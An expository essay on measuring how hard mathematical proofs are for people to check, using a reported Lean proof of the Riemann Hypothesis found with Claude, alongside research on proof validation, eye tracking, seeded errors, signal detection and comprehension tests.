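# Measuring how hard a proof is for people to check

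## What people check in a proof, and why length does not measure it

A mathematical proof is an argument that leads from accepted assumptions to a claim by steps that a reader can test. Mathematicians mostly write informal proofs, in ordinary language mixed with symbols, and leave out whatever they expect readers to fill in. A formal proof leaves nothing out and uses a fully specified language, so a program can test every step. Such programs are called proof assistants, and examples include Lean, Metamath, Mizar and Isabelle. Programmers use the same tools to prove that software meets its specification, a formal statement of what it should do. Checking a proof means deciding whether it establishes its claim. In both fields, someone has to decide how much of the result people should read, and for that they need some idea of how hard it is to check. The most obvious measure is length.

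### The Riemann Hypothesis in Lean

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … extended to complex values of s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed.

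Alpöge released the proof as Lean code instead of a conventional paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) puts its length at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled every file and then ran the proof through checkers that other developers had written independently of Lean. One of them, nanoda, accepted it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds; another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. On 21 November, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, the main shared library of formal mathematics for Lean, said in a joint statement that they had full confidence in the proof. ENTER.CO quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet.

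The announcement also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Three days later, Alpöge said the page count was a joke. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," he wrote in the post, which Business Standard reports, and he expected much of the material to turn out to be unnecessary. He had already predicted in his original note that others would simplify the argument massively and soon. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by Zvi, reprints part of that note.

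They did so within the week. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published two new Lean proofs of the same theorems, which Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes. The compact one has about 76,000 lines, not counting comments and blanks. The other, which the team laid out for people to read, has about 300,000. Anyone who ranked the two by line count would therefore hand a reader the version that its makers did not intend for reading. ("Readable" is the makers' own description, of course, and nobody should take it for a finding about readers.)

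### How a kernel spends its time, and how a reader does

Lean treats a proof as an object that a program can build and inspect. Suppose a file contains a proof p of some claim A, and a proof f that A implies B. Applying f to p gives a proof of B, and the program only has to check that p proves exactly the claim that f requires. Long proofs break down into very many steps of roughly this size. Users rarely write these steps themselves. They type short commands called tactics, and Lean works out the steps. The finished object then goes to the kernel, the small part of the system that accepts or rejects each step. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, tells users that they need to trust only the kernel, because if a tactic goes wrong, the kernel rejects what it produced.

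The kernel itself could have a bug, so the independent checkers matter. Developers have written kernels for Lean in several programming languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, hosts these kernels side by side so that disagreements between them reveal errors.

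A kernel checks every step of a proof, whether it is a routine estimate or the central idea. If the proof has n steps and step i takes time tᵢ, the total is t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ, which grows as the file grows. Lean's developers used a measure of this form in Lean FRO's first-year review, the time needed to compile and check a million lines of code. But even for a machine, length is only a rough guide to checking time, because a single step can require a long computation. When Sutherland ran another checker, lean4lean, five of the 175,187 modules hit a limit on computation and passed only after he raised it. Compiling, which includes running the tactics, is slower still. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented server, while the compact version takes one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine that already has Mathlib built. The line count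 fell by a factor of about 230, while the time fell by a factor of ten to twenty on weaker hardware.

The sum fails in a different way for people, because nobody reads at a constant rate. At ten seconds a line, the original proof would take 24 years of full-time work and the compact version a little over five weeks. But a number theorist will pass over a page of familiar estimates at a glance and may then spend a week on one line, because it depends on an idea she has not met or on something forty pages back. Adding another page of familiar estimates would take her almost no extra time, while deleting the sentence that explained the difficult line would make the proof shorter but much harder for her to check.

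### One theorem at many lengths

Length is the simplest text measure. A text measure is a number we compute from the proof itself to predict an outcome, and an outcome is something we can observe in readers, such as the time they take or the errors they miss. A good text measure should at least depend on the argument. The Riemann proof is an unusually clean test of this because the same theorem now has proofs whose lengths differ by a factor of several hundred.

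Volunteers first tried to cut the original down mechanically, in a project called rh-trim. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the code; the rest builds the tools for it, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. Yet when they deleted everything that the main theorems never use, they removed only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled. The excess lay in roundabout arguments, which a program looking for unused lines cannot find. Sernau has outlined how his team got further. They unfolded the definitions until they had one long flat proof, looked for simplifications across what had been file boundaries, and then folded the result up again. For some parts they needed entirely new arguments.

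Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* argues that shortening a proof requires understanding it. That was a fair description of mathematics until recently, but the compact version is at least a partial counterexample, because no mathematician had read it through when it appeared. Another case in the article fits the claim better. OpenAI published a 49-page proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis in October, and a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise the argument in half a page.

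Two proofs of nearly the same length can also differ greatly in how familiar they are to readers. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) records that Claude completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shortly before the Riemann release, in eleven days and about fourteen million lines. Specialists have studied and taught the argument for Fermat since the 1990s, so a reader of that file knows what to expect, which no reader of the Riemann file could. A draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI, is much shorter, at about 900 pages, but Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are still working through it. Because the draft is informal, they can't use a kernel to check it.

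Attempts to turn the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics give the proof still other lengths. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* lists two book-length reconstructions, written largely with the help of AI systems. No one has yet independently reviewed either one in full.

| Text | Length | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude, Lean | 17.4 million lines | Several checkers accept it; a single file has comments |
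| Sernau and colleagues, readable Lean version | about 300,000 lines | Checkers accept it; includes a guide for readers |
| Sernau and colleagues, compact Lean version | about 76,000 lines | Checkers accept it |
| rh-lean-roadmap, exposition | 1,687 pages | No full independent human review |
| Bartosz Naskręcki, exposition | 1,155 pages | No full independent human review |
| Michael Rubinstein, draft of 22 November | 265 pages | Incomplete; some intermediate results lack readable proofs |
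| Olga Holtz, note of 2 December | 6 pages | Leaves the hardest inequality unproved |

Holtz's note, which MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) explains, is very short. Holtz, who teaches at Berkeley, defines a weighted sum over prime numbers and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. She proves that if this sum stays below a certain rate of growth, the Riemann Hypothesis must hold. Any zero off the line with real part 1/2 would produce a pole in an associated integral transform, and the pole would force the sum to exceed the bound. A specialist can check this argument in the ordinary way. But Holtz says in her introduction that she does not prove that the sum respects the bound, so the reader must go back to the Lean code for that part.

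The de Bruijn factor is an established way to compare formal and informal length. Computational Complexity (2026) defines it as the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one. It is of little use here because the formal length could be 76,000 lines or 17 million, and the human length depends on which unfinished exposition one picks.

### Steps, statement and argument

A person reading a formal proof may want to know whether the steps follow, whether the formal statement means what the author claims, or how and why the argument works. These are separate tasks, and a machine takes over only the first.

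The kernel checks whether the steps follow, but someone has to make sure that nothing has bypassed it. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists the usual gaps. An author can add an axiom that assumes what needed proof, leave a lemma unproved with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean accepts, or use a tactic that passes part of the verification to the compiler. A reader can find these gaps without reading the proof, because one command prints every axiom a theorem depends on. Sutherland found that the five main theorems of the Riemann release depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

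The kernel cannot judge whether the formal statement, which is the claim written in the proof assistant's language, and the definitions it depends on express the intended claim. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version of the Riemann Hypothesis is that for every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0, if s is not one of −2, −4, −6, … and s ≠ 1, then s has real part 1/2. Theformal statement excludes s = 1 because ordinary mathematics gives the zeta function no value there, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so the library assigns one. The statement also depends on the library's definitions of the zeta function and the complex numbers, and a mistake in any of them could turn the theorem into a different one without the kernel detecting it.

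In this case people had done that reading in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) presented the formal statement well before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit one. Sutherland confirmed with software that Alpöge's theorem uses the library's definition. He also tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, because a faulty definition would probably break one of those equivalences.

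Other releases offer less protection. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to a wider family of zeta functions. Root.cz reports that an independent check found that the code compiles and relies on exactly three declared extra axioms. Someone still has to confirm that those axioms match the published theorems they stand for. Lean users had worried about this kind of problem for some time. In a discussion on Lean Zulip (2025), the community's chat forum, one participant recalled that others had quickly found ways to cheat a proposed scheme for trading verified proofs, and another asked how to specify target theorems so that people can tell what a proof has proved.

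The length of the proof doesn't affect how hard it is to check the statement. All three Lean versions prove the same five theorems, so checking the statement takes the same effort whether the proof has 76,000 lines or 17 million.

Interviewed in WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London distinguishes knowing that a proof exists from understanding it, and expects new conjectures and perhaps new fields to come only from understanding. Radziwiłł was blunter in a comment collected in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, saying that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that the release contains no answer. Still, people can use a theorem without understanding its proof. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet $L$-functions* (2026), a paper from the same month, already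 cites the Lean theorems by name alongside Sutherland's verification logs.

### Where the difficulty lies

When a reader gets stuck, the cause may be the argument, its presentation or the reader's background. Any measure that does not separate these causes will be hard to interpret.

Some of a proof's difficulty comes from the argument itself, and rewriting can't remove it. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge singles out a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, and credits Claude with the idea. For a sum over numbers up to X, the chain has length √X, so it grows without limit as X does. An exposition can motivate such a step, but a reader who wants the proof still has to work through it.

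Presentation covers everything an author could change while keeping the argument: the order of the material, the names, the comments, how detailed each step is, and which ideas get their own definitions, so that one word can stand for several pages. The original release did badly on nearly all of these. The two versions by Sernau and colleagues are close to a natural experiment on presentation, because the same team proved the same theorems in the same language, though they may also have changed parts of the argument.

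How hard a proof is to check depends on the reader's background, even among professionals. HeadTopics reports that Alpöge admits the proof uses methods outside his field which he does not fully understand. This is common in mathematics even without AI. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* describes specialists who can barely follow the abstracts of papers in a neighbouring area. It also recalls that Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, turned to the formalisation community in 2020 because no one else knew the area well enough to vouch for his proof. Radziwiłł's half-page summary can probably be that short because the people he has in mind already know how to fill in the missing steps. A graduate student might find the 49 pages easier.

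### Surveyability, verification and discovery

Philosophers took up these questions when mathematicians first began using computers in proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check more than a thousand cases. Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians had until then been able to survey a proof, that is, look it over and check it in full. No one could survey this one, so in his view anyone who accepted the theorem was relying partly on a computer experiment.

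O. Bradley Bassler later pointed out, in *The surveyability of mathematical proof* (2006), that "surveyability" covers two abilities, surveying each step and surveying the proof as a whole to see how it fits together. In the Riemann case, the kernel has checked every step but gives readers no view of the whole. Rubinstein has published a fifteen-step outline of the central argument, which gives readers some view of the whole but not enough to vouch for the details.

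Three computer scientists, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, raised a different objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, simplify it and use it. They thought formal proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone ever to do this. In the weeks after 20 November, dozens of people recompiled the Riemann code, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), and others rewrote it, explained it and cited it, which is partial evidence against their view. But the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and an ordinary verified program attracts no such attention. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still requires a social process of publication,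 at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians.

The philosopher Michael Detlefsen also distinguished the difficulty of verifying a proof from the difficulty of discovering one. *On the difficulty of discovering mathematical proofs* (Arana and Stafford, 2023) takes up his distinction. What Detlefsen calls verificational complexity is the difficulty of determining whether a given string of symbols is a proof in a given system, and logicians have mostly measured it by length. This is close to the kernel's task, so length is a tolerable measure there. But a shorter proof can be harder to discover. The logician Richard Statman showed that some claims have proofs that become exponentially longer without lemmas, the intermediate results that a mathematician proves once and then uses. Lemmas therefore make proofs shorter, but someone has to think of the right lemma,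 and often nothing in the claim suggests it.

A human reader of a finished proof tries to understand it, which is different from discovering it or verifying it in this sense. Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks to find their proof, and the fastest checker verified it in three minutes, but in December mathematicians were still trying to understand it. Arana and Stafford examine a measure of how tangled the connections in a proof are, and argue that Alessandra Carbone's version of it fails as a measure of discovery. They suggest that tangling might still bear on how hard a proof is to understand, and that size need not be the best guide to that either. Their argument rests on the structure of formal proofs, and only observing readers can settle whether people struggle more with tangled ones.

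## Observing readers: time, missed errors and comprehension

Most of the evidence on how people check proofs comes from mathematics education, where researchers call this proof validation. They mostly use proofs of a page or less, so that students and professors can read the same ones. These proofs are much shorter and easier than the Riemann proof, but the methods apply to it too, and the findings rule out some simple ideas about what readers do.

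### How mathematicians check

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) asked eight research mathematicians in the southern United States to think aloud while they checked arguments in number theory, which none of them specialised in. Four of the arguments came from students and claimed to show that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. Four more were at the level of an expository journal, including one that Weber had deliberately written to be invalid.

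Seven of the eight mathematicians began with the structure of the argument, checking what it assumed and whether those assumptions suited the claim, before they went through the lines. For example, one mathematician immediately rejected a student's argument because it started with n = 3m, which was what it was supposed to prove.

In the line-by-line stage, the mathematicians' effort varied widely from step to step. Of the 225 assertions they judged between them, they accepted 122 at once, rejected 20 and could not decide on six. They accepted the other 77 only after some work, and 71 of those were in the harder arguments. They constructed something that would pass as a proof of the step for just 15 of the 77, gave an informal reason for 33 and relied on examples for 19. One mathematician had to decide whether 3^a + 1 always leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 when a is even. He tried a =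 2, got 10, and accepted the claim, which is true. These readers accepted more than half the steps with almost no effort and got past many of the others by shortcuts that no one could predict from the logic alone, so expert reading is not just a slower version of what a proof assistant's kernel does.

Mathematicians interviewed for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejia-Ramos, 2011) described two ways of reading, which the paper calls zooming in and zooming out. Zooming in means filling the gaps between one line and the next, and zooming out means asking whether the main blocks of the argument fit together. A follow-up survey of 118 mathematicians at leading American departments largely agreed with the interviews (Weber and Mejia-Ramos, 2014). The computer scientist Richard Lipton argues more strongly for zooming out. In *Proof Checking* (2020), he compares claimed solutions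 of famous problems to perpetual motion machines, which can be rejected without inspecting every gear because the laws of thermodynamics rule them out. An expert can often reject a proof in the same way if it ignores a known barrier, but a reader who finds no such barrier still has to check the argument.

### What eye movements add

People can be wrong about how they read, so Inglis and Alcock recorded eye movements in their 2012 study, *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*. The participants were 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University in England. They read six short arguments on a screen with infrared cameras beneath it, taking as long as they liked, and judged each one "valid" or "invalid". The first four were the student arguments from Weber's study, which Annie and John Selden had used to test undergraduates.

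| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Undergraduates who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If 3 divides n², 3 divides n: confused cases | 0 | 9 |
| 2. Same claim, by contradiction | 7 | 11 |
| 3. Same claim, key step unexplained | 5 | 4 |
| 4. Same claim, assumes what it should prove | 0 | 11 |
| 5. The integral of 1/x, by a limit | 6 | 11 |
| 6. Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1, one false step | 0 | 8 |

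A reader's eyes pause, usually for 150 to 500 milliseconds, and then jump. Inglis and Alcock found that undergraduates spent 55 per cent of their time on formulae, compared with 45 per cent for mathematicians. The mathematicians also jumped between lines about 50 per cent more often, 79 times per proof against 53, and most of the extra jumps were between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock suspected that the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason why one line follows from the line before. To test this, they sorted the line breaks in argument 6 by whether they call for such a reason, and counted how often each reader went back to the previous line and then returned. On average, mathematicians did this about 15 more times at the breaks that need a reason than at the others, while undergraduates did it five more times. This suggests that much of the work of checking a proof is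 working out what the author left out.

The researchers found no sign of zooming out, or skimming a proof before reading it line by line. A reader who skims first should reach the last line early, but the mathematicians first looked at it, on average, halfway through their reading time. One mathematician said afterwards that she normally scans a proof first, but her eye movements did not show this.

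Weber and Mejía-Ramos replied in 2013 that averages hide differences between readers, and that in many individual readings the eyes had reached the last line much sooner than the averages suggested. Inglis and Alcock answered in *Skimming* that one early glance can be an accident, such as a head movement or the return from a blink. In the reading that Weber and Mejía-Ramos had analysed in most detail, the eyes reached the last line after 0.6 per cent of the reading time and did not return to it until 51 per cent. Inglis and Alcock examined every pause by all 12 mathematicians on that proof and concluded that nobody had finished a first pass in much less than 30 per cent of the reading time, which is too slow to count as skimming.

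Both sides accepted that longer proofs might be different. Inglis and Alcock (2018) then recorded experts reading whole research papers for *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, and again found no skimming. This is a good reason to distrust what mathematicians say about their own reading. It doesn't quite refute Weber's first stage, because a reader can often tell the structure of a proof from its opening assumptions without looking ahead.

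Eye movements may also fail to distinguish reading to check a proof from reading to understand it. In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) instructed experts and novices to do one or the other and found negligible differences in eye movements between the two tasks. An experimenter who wants to study checking in particular therefore has to rely on readers' final judgements.

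### Time to a verdict

Time is the easiest outcome to record and the one that matters most to anyone who pays reviewers. Researchers can compare it across proofs as different as a page of algebra and a Lean file, but it is misleading on its own.

In the Loughborough experiment, first-year students and professional mathematicians did not differ significantly in total reading time, so by that measure the six arguments were about as hard for both groups. But on the three arguments with clear mistakes, the students gave 28 wrong verdicts out of 54, and the mathematicians gave none out of 36.

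Suppose twenty people read a flawed version of proof A in an average of six minutes, and eight of them accept it. Twenty others take an average of twelve minutes to read a flawed version of proof B, and two accept it. The times alone would make A twice as easy to check as B, but 40 per cent of A's readers missed the flaw. They probably didn't stop at the line that needed careful checking, which also made them faster. If they had worked until they were as reliable as B's readers, they might well have needed more than twelve minutes.

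Time can mislead in the other direction too. The mathematician who rejected the student's argument at its second line finished quickly because the flaw came early, so his time doesn't measure how hard the rest of the proof is to check. The most reliable times therefore come from readers who were given a sound version and correctly accepted it, while readers given the flawed version show how often errors are missed. Researchers can also give everyone the same number of minutes and compare only the errors.

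Some readers never reach a verdict. Weber allowed 45 minutes for the four harder arguments, and five of his eight mathematicians got through only two of them. Four of the mathematicians could not decide whether one step was justified in a proof that the *American Mathematical Monthly* had published. Dropping such readers from the analysis makes the proof look easier than it was. It is better to record them as needing at least the time they had, and standard methods for survival data can handle such records.

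### Seeded errors and sensitivity

To find out what readers miss, an experimenter needs proofs with known flaws. A flaw put in on purpose is called a seeded error. The experiment also needs sound proofs, because a reader who rejected everything would get a perfect score if only caught errors counted. The results from the flawed and sound proofs then have to be combined.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint tone in noise, provides one. It assumes that each proof leaves the reader with some overall impression of soundness, that these impressions vary along a bell curve, and that the reader accepts a proof when the impression exceeds a personal threshold. Sound proofs make a better impression on average than flawed ones. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the reader's sensitivity, d′. If H is the proportion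 of sound proofs that the reader accepts and F the proportion of flawed ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the area to its left. Since z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.4) is −0.25, readers who accept 90 per cent of sound proofs and 40 per cent of flawed ones have a d′ of about 1.5.

| Readers | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | d′ |
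|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 40% | 1.28 + 0.25 ≈ 1.5 |
| Strict | 60% | 10% | 0.25 + 1.28 ≈ 1.5 |
| More sensitive | 90% | 10% | 1.28 + 1.28 ≈ 2.6 |

The strict readers catch 90 per cent of the flaws and the lenient ones only 60 per cent, but the two groups are equally good at telling sound proofs from flawed ones. The strict readers need less evidence to reject a proof, so they also reject more sound ones.

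Inglis and Alcock did not score their readers this way, because they considered the validity of arguments 2, 3 and 5 to be debatable. Their data still allow a rough calculation if argument 2, which the Seldens had presented as the genuine proof in their set, is treated as sound and arguments 1, 4 and 6 as flawed. The undergraduates accepted the sound argument 61 per cent of the time and the flawed ones 52 per cent of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.2, close to guessing. The mathematicians accepted no flawed argument, so their uncorrected d′ is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each total, and gives a d′ of about 2.4. The calculation therefore separates the two groups, which reading time could not do, but a single sound proof is far too little for a serious estimate, particularly one that five of the twelve mathematicians rejected.

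The same formula can describe a proof instead of a reader. The experimenter prepares a sound and a flawed version of each proof, shows each reader only one of the two, and pools the verdicts. A lower d′ means that the proof is harder to check, provided the readers are comparable. Separating the readers' ability from the proof's difficulty takes a further statistical model. The method also needs a fairly large number of readers. With twenty readers per version and the acceptance rates of the lenient group, a 95 per cent confidence interval for d′ runs from about 0.6 to 2.5. With a hundred per version, it still runs from about 1.1 to 2.0.

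Experimenters need to choose the flaws with some care, because a single seeded error only shows how hard that error is to see. Argument 6 wrongly claims that every number leaving remainder 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor that also does. Anyone who thinks of 9 can refute this, since its only prime factor is 3. A missing case or a misused definition might take much longer to find. Undergraduates sometimes accept an argument that proves the converse of the theorem, and some of them later admit that they had not read the theorem first. This is worrying for formal proofs, because the parts people have to check are the statement and its definitions, so an experimenter would have to seed the errors there.

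Readers should also have to point to the flaw, because some reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason, and a count of verdicts would still credit them. In an earlier experiment that Weber recounts, 13 undergraduates read a flawed proof in real analysis. Six rejected it, but only two of them for a legitimate mathematical reason.

What readers know about a proof's author can also affect how they check it. Weber found that mathematicians check a student's proof differently from a colleague's, and Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos argue in *How mathematicians obtain conviction* that mathematicians are sometimes convinced of a result by the authority of its source. If only half the readers know that a machine wrote the proof, or that a kernel has accepted it, they may well apply a different threshold for accepting it than the other half. Signal detection can partly correct for this, but telling all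 readers the same thing is simpler.

### When experts disagree about the answer

Calculating a sensitivity score requires knowing which proofs are valid, and for informal proofs there isn't always an agreed answer. Selden and Selden wrote that mathematicians show remarkably uniform agreement about validity, but they had not tested this. In the Loughborough study, the mathematicians were unanimous on three of the six arguments and disagreed about the rest.

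Some of the disagreement was about style, and some was about how much a proof may leave out. Argument 3 goes straight from n·n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n. This follows from the theorem that a prime dividing a product must divide one of the factors, which the student doesn't mention. All eight of Weber's mathematicians noticed the gap and could fill it, but five rejected the argument, with reservations, because they did not know what the student was entitled to assume. Argument 5 split the Loughborough group six to six. One mathematician said that it was probably valid but had "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood".

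In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) tested whether mathematicians disagree about a proof's validity only because some overlook a problem that others could point out. They asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus. Opinion was substantially divided, and applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians did. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Most did not change their minds, either because they had already noticed the problem or because they did not think it mattered. Inglis and colleagues concluded that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

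Mathematicians mostly agree about ordinary proofs, however. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked nearly a hundred mathematicians to judge five arguments. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that more than 98 per cent accepted each of two ordinary textbook proofs, and more than 98 per cent rejected an argument from numerical evidence alone. Only 39 per cent accepted a proof consisting of a picture, and 62 per cent accepted one that relied on a computer. So experts can serve as an answer key for standard arguments with ordinary amounts of detail, but they are least reliable when a proof is unusual or relies partly on a computer.

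Publication does not guarantee that a proof is correct. The sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen, who interviewed 95 editors of mathematics journals about peer review, notes that mathematicians know the published literature contains many mistakes. Referees also treat validity as a matter of degree. Scientific American describes a recent trial in which paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade proofs by AI systems. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, but some answers were still borderline. A study of informal proofs could likewise ask readers how much repair a proof needs.

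Missed errors are much easier to measure with formal proofs. The kernel either accepts every step or it doesn't, so nobody can dispute whether the author has left out too much, and an experimenter who plants an error in a definition knows exactly where it is. Lean files may therefore be better material than the textbook proofs used in nearly all of this research, although far fewer people can read Lean.

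### Comprehension tests

A reader can judge a proof correctly without being able to say how it works. To measure understanding separately, Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues proposed in 2012 that a test should cover seven things. Each is illustrated below with an example question about argument 2. That argument starts from the assumption that n is not a multiple of 3. Then n is 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, and in both cases n² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3.

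| What the test covers | Example question |
|---|---|
| Meaning of terms and statements | What does it mean for 3 to divide n²? |
| Logical status of statements | Why does the proof begin by supposing that n is not a multiple of 3? |
| Justification of claims | Why is 3(3k² + 2k) + 1 not a multiple of 3? |
| Summary through main ideas | What is the argument in one sentence? |
| Modular structure | What would be missing without the case 3k + 2? |
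| Transfer to another context | Replace 3 by 4. Where does the argument fail? |
| Illustration with examples | What happens in the proof when n = 7? |

The first three rows concern single lines, and the others concern the whole proof. The transfer question is harder than it looks because a reader has to see that 4k + 2 is not a multiple of 4 although its square is. Someone who has only verified the algebra for 3 may not have noticed which part of it depends on the choice of number.

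Good tests of this kind take a lot of work to develop. In 2017 some of the same researchers published multiple-choice tests for three proofs, after interviewing students and mathematicians and running several rounds of trials. In the United States, the items in each test were consistent enough with one another, with a reliability coefficient above 0.7. When English undergraduates took the test on the uncountability of the real numbers between 0 and 1, the coefficient fell to 0.53, and they got about four of the twelve questions right.

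A deeper problem is that comprehension scores are hard to compare across proofs, because each proof needs its own questions. If readers average eight out of twelve on the test for proof A and five on the test for proof B, proof B may be harder to understand, or its questions may be harder. Using the same question templates for both, such as "why does line k follow?" for randomly chosen k, would reduce this problem but not remove it. Comprehension scores are safer for comparing two presentations of the same argument, because every reader can answer the same questions. The two Lean versions of the Riemann proof by Sernau and colleagues would be obvious candidates if each could get enough readers.

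### Understanding as reconstructing a plan

The seven-part model lists abilities without explaining what connects them. Hamami and Morris offer an explanation in *Understanding in Mathematics*. They treat a proof as a report of something its author did on purpose. The author intended to show the theorem, divided that intention into smaller ones, and kept dividing until each remaining piece was an inference that could be made directly. Hamami and Morris call the resulting tree, with the theorem at its root, the plan of the proof. A reader understands the proof if she can rebuild the tree and reproduce the reasoning behind each choice, seeing why an author with that goal would divide it that way.

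The paper's own small example is a proof that n² + 3n is even for every integer n. The proof treats even and odd n separately. For even n, it substitutes n = 2k and takes out a factor of 2, and for odd n it does the same with n = 2k + 1. The plan contains seven decisions, where a decision is any place a goal is replaced by smaller steps.

A reader can verify this proof without any of that, by going down the page and checking that each line follows. Hamami and Morris point out that the order differs too, because the last inference on the page, which combines the two cases, belongs to the first decision in the plan. They illustrate the gap between the two activities with James McKay's proof of Cauchy's theorem, which says that if a prime p divides the number of elements in a finite group, then some element has order p. McKay considers all lists of p elements whose product is the identity, puts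 lists that are rotations of one another into the same class, and counts the classes. A student in a first algebra course can follow every step. But lists and rotations don't appear in the theorem, and the student may confirm the whole proof without knowing why anyone would try them.

The account leads to a number, at least in principle. Hamami and Morris suggest that the degree of understanding is the proportion of the plan that the reader has reconstructed, possibly with more weight on decisions that take more ingenuity. If decision i has weight wᵢ, and rᵢ is 1 when the reader can account for it and 0 when she can't, her score is

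U = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

In a test, readers would first arrange the goals of the proof in a tree, or restore a tree from shuffled pieces. The experimenter would then stop at individual goals, hide what follows, and ask them what they would do next and why. The same readers would also look for errors planted in the proof, to show whether understanding differs from verification as the account predicts. If it does, they should catch nearly all the errors in a proof such as McKay's but do badly on the questions about the plan.

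The test's main weakness is its weights. If they are equal, a reader of the small example who can explain six of the seven decisions scores 86 per cent, even if the one she can't explain is the split into even and odd, on which all the others depend. Setting unequal weights requires someone to judge how hard each decision is, which is a large part of what the test was meant to find out. Hamami and Morris leave the question of what score would count as a good understanding to empirical work.

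The eye-movement results also count slightly against the account. If people who want to understand a proof process it in the order of the plan, we might expect their eyes to move differently from those of people who only want to check it, and Panse and colleagues saw almost no difference. But readers could rebuild a plan in their heads while looking down the page in the usual way.

Machine-generated proofs raise a further problem for this account because there may have been no plan. Hamami and Morris say that a reader can treat a proof by an AI system trained on human proofs as if a rational author had written it. That seems reasonable when the proof has a plan to find. But much of the excess in the original Riemann files lay in roundabout arguments, and a reader might search for the purpose of a detour that had none. A test would need several reference plans, or judges who can accept any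 sensible plan.

### Comparing two proofs at a time

People are poor at rating things on an absolute scale and much better at saying which of two has more of some quality. Comparative judgement relies on this. The experimenter shows each judge a series of pairs and asks only which proof is harder to check. The Bradley-Terry model then turns the choices into a scale. It gives every proof a difficulty b and assumes that the probability of a judge calling proof i harder than proof j is

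e^(bᵢ) / (e^(bᵢ) + e^(bⱼ)).

If judges call proof A harder than proof B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, and A lies ln 3 ≈ 1.1 above B on the scale. If they call B harder than proof C two times out of three, B lies ln 2 ≈ 0.7 above C. The model then predicts odds of 6 to 1 for A against C, so judges should choose A about 86 per cent of the time. If they choose A only half the time, difficulty isn't a single scale for these proofs, and no single text measure will predict difficulty. Twenty proofs make 190 pairs, but no judge has to see them all, because the model is fitted to all the judges' choices together.

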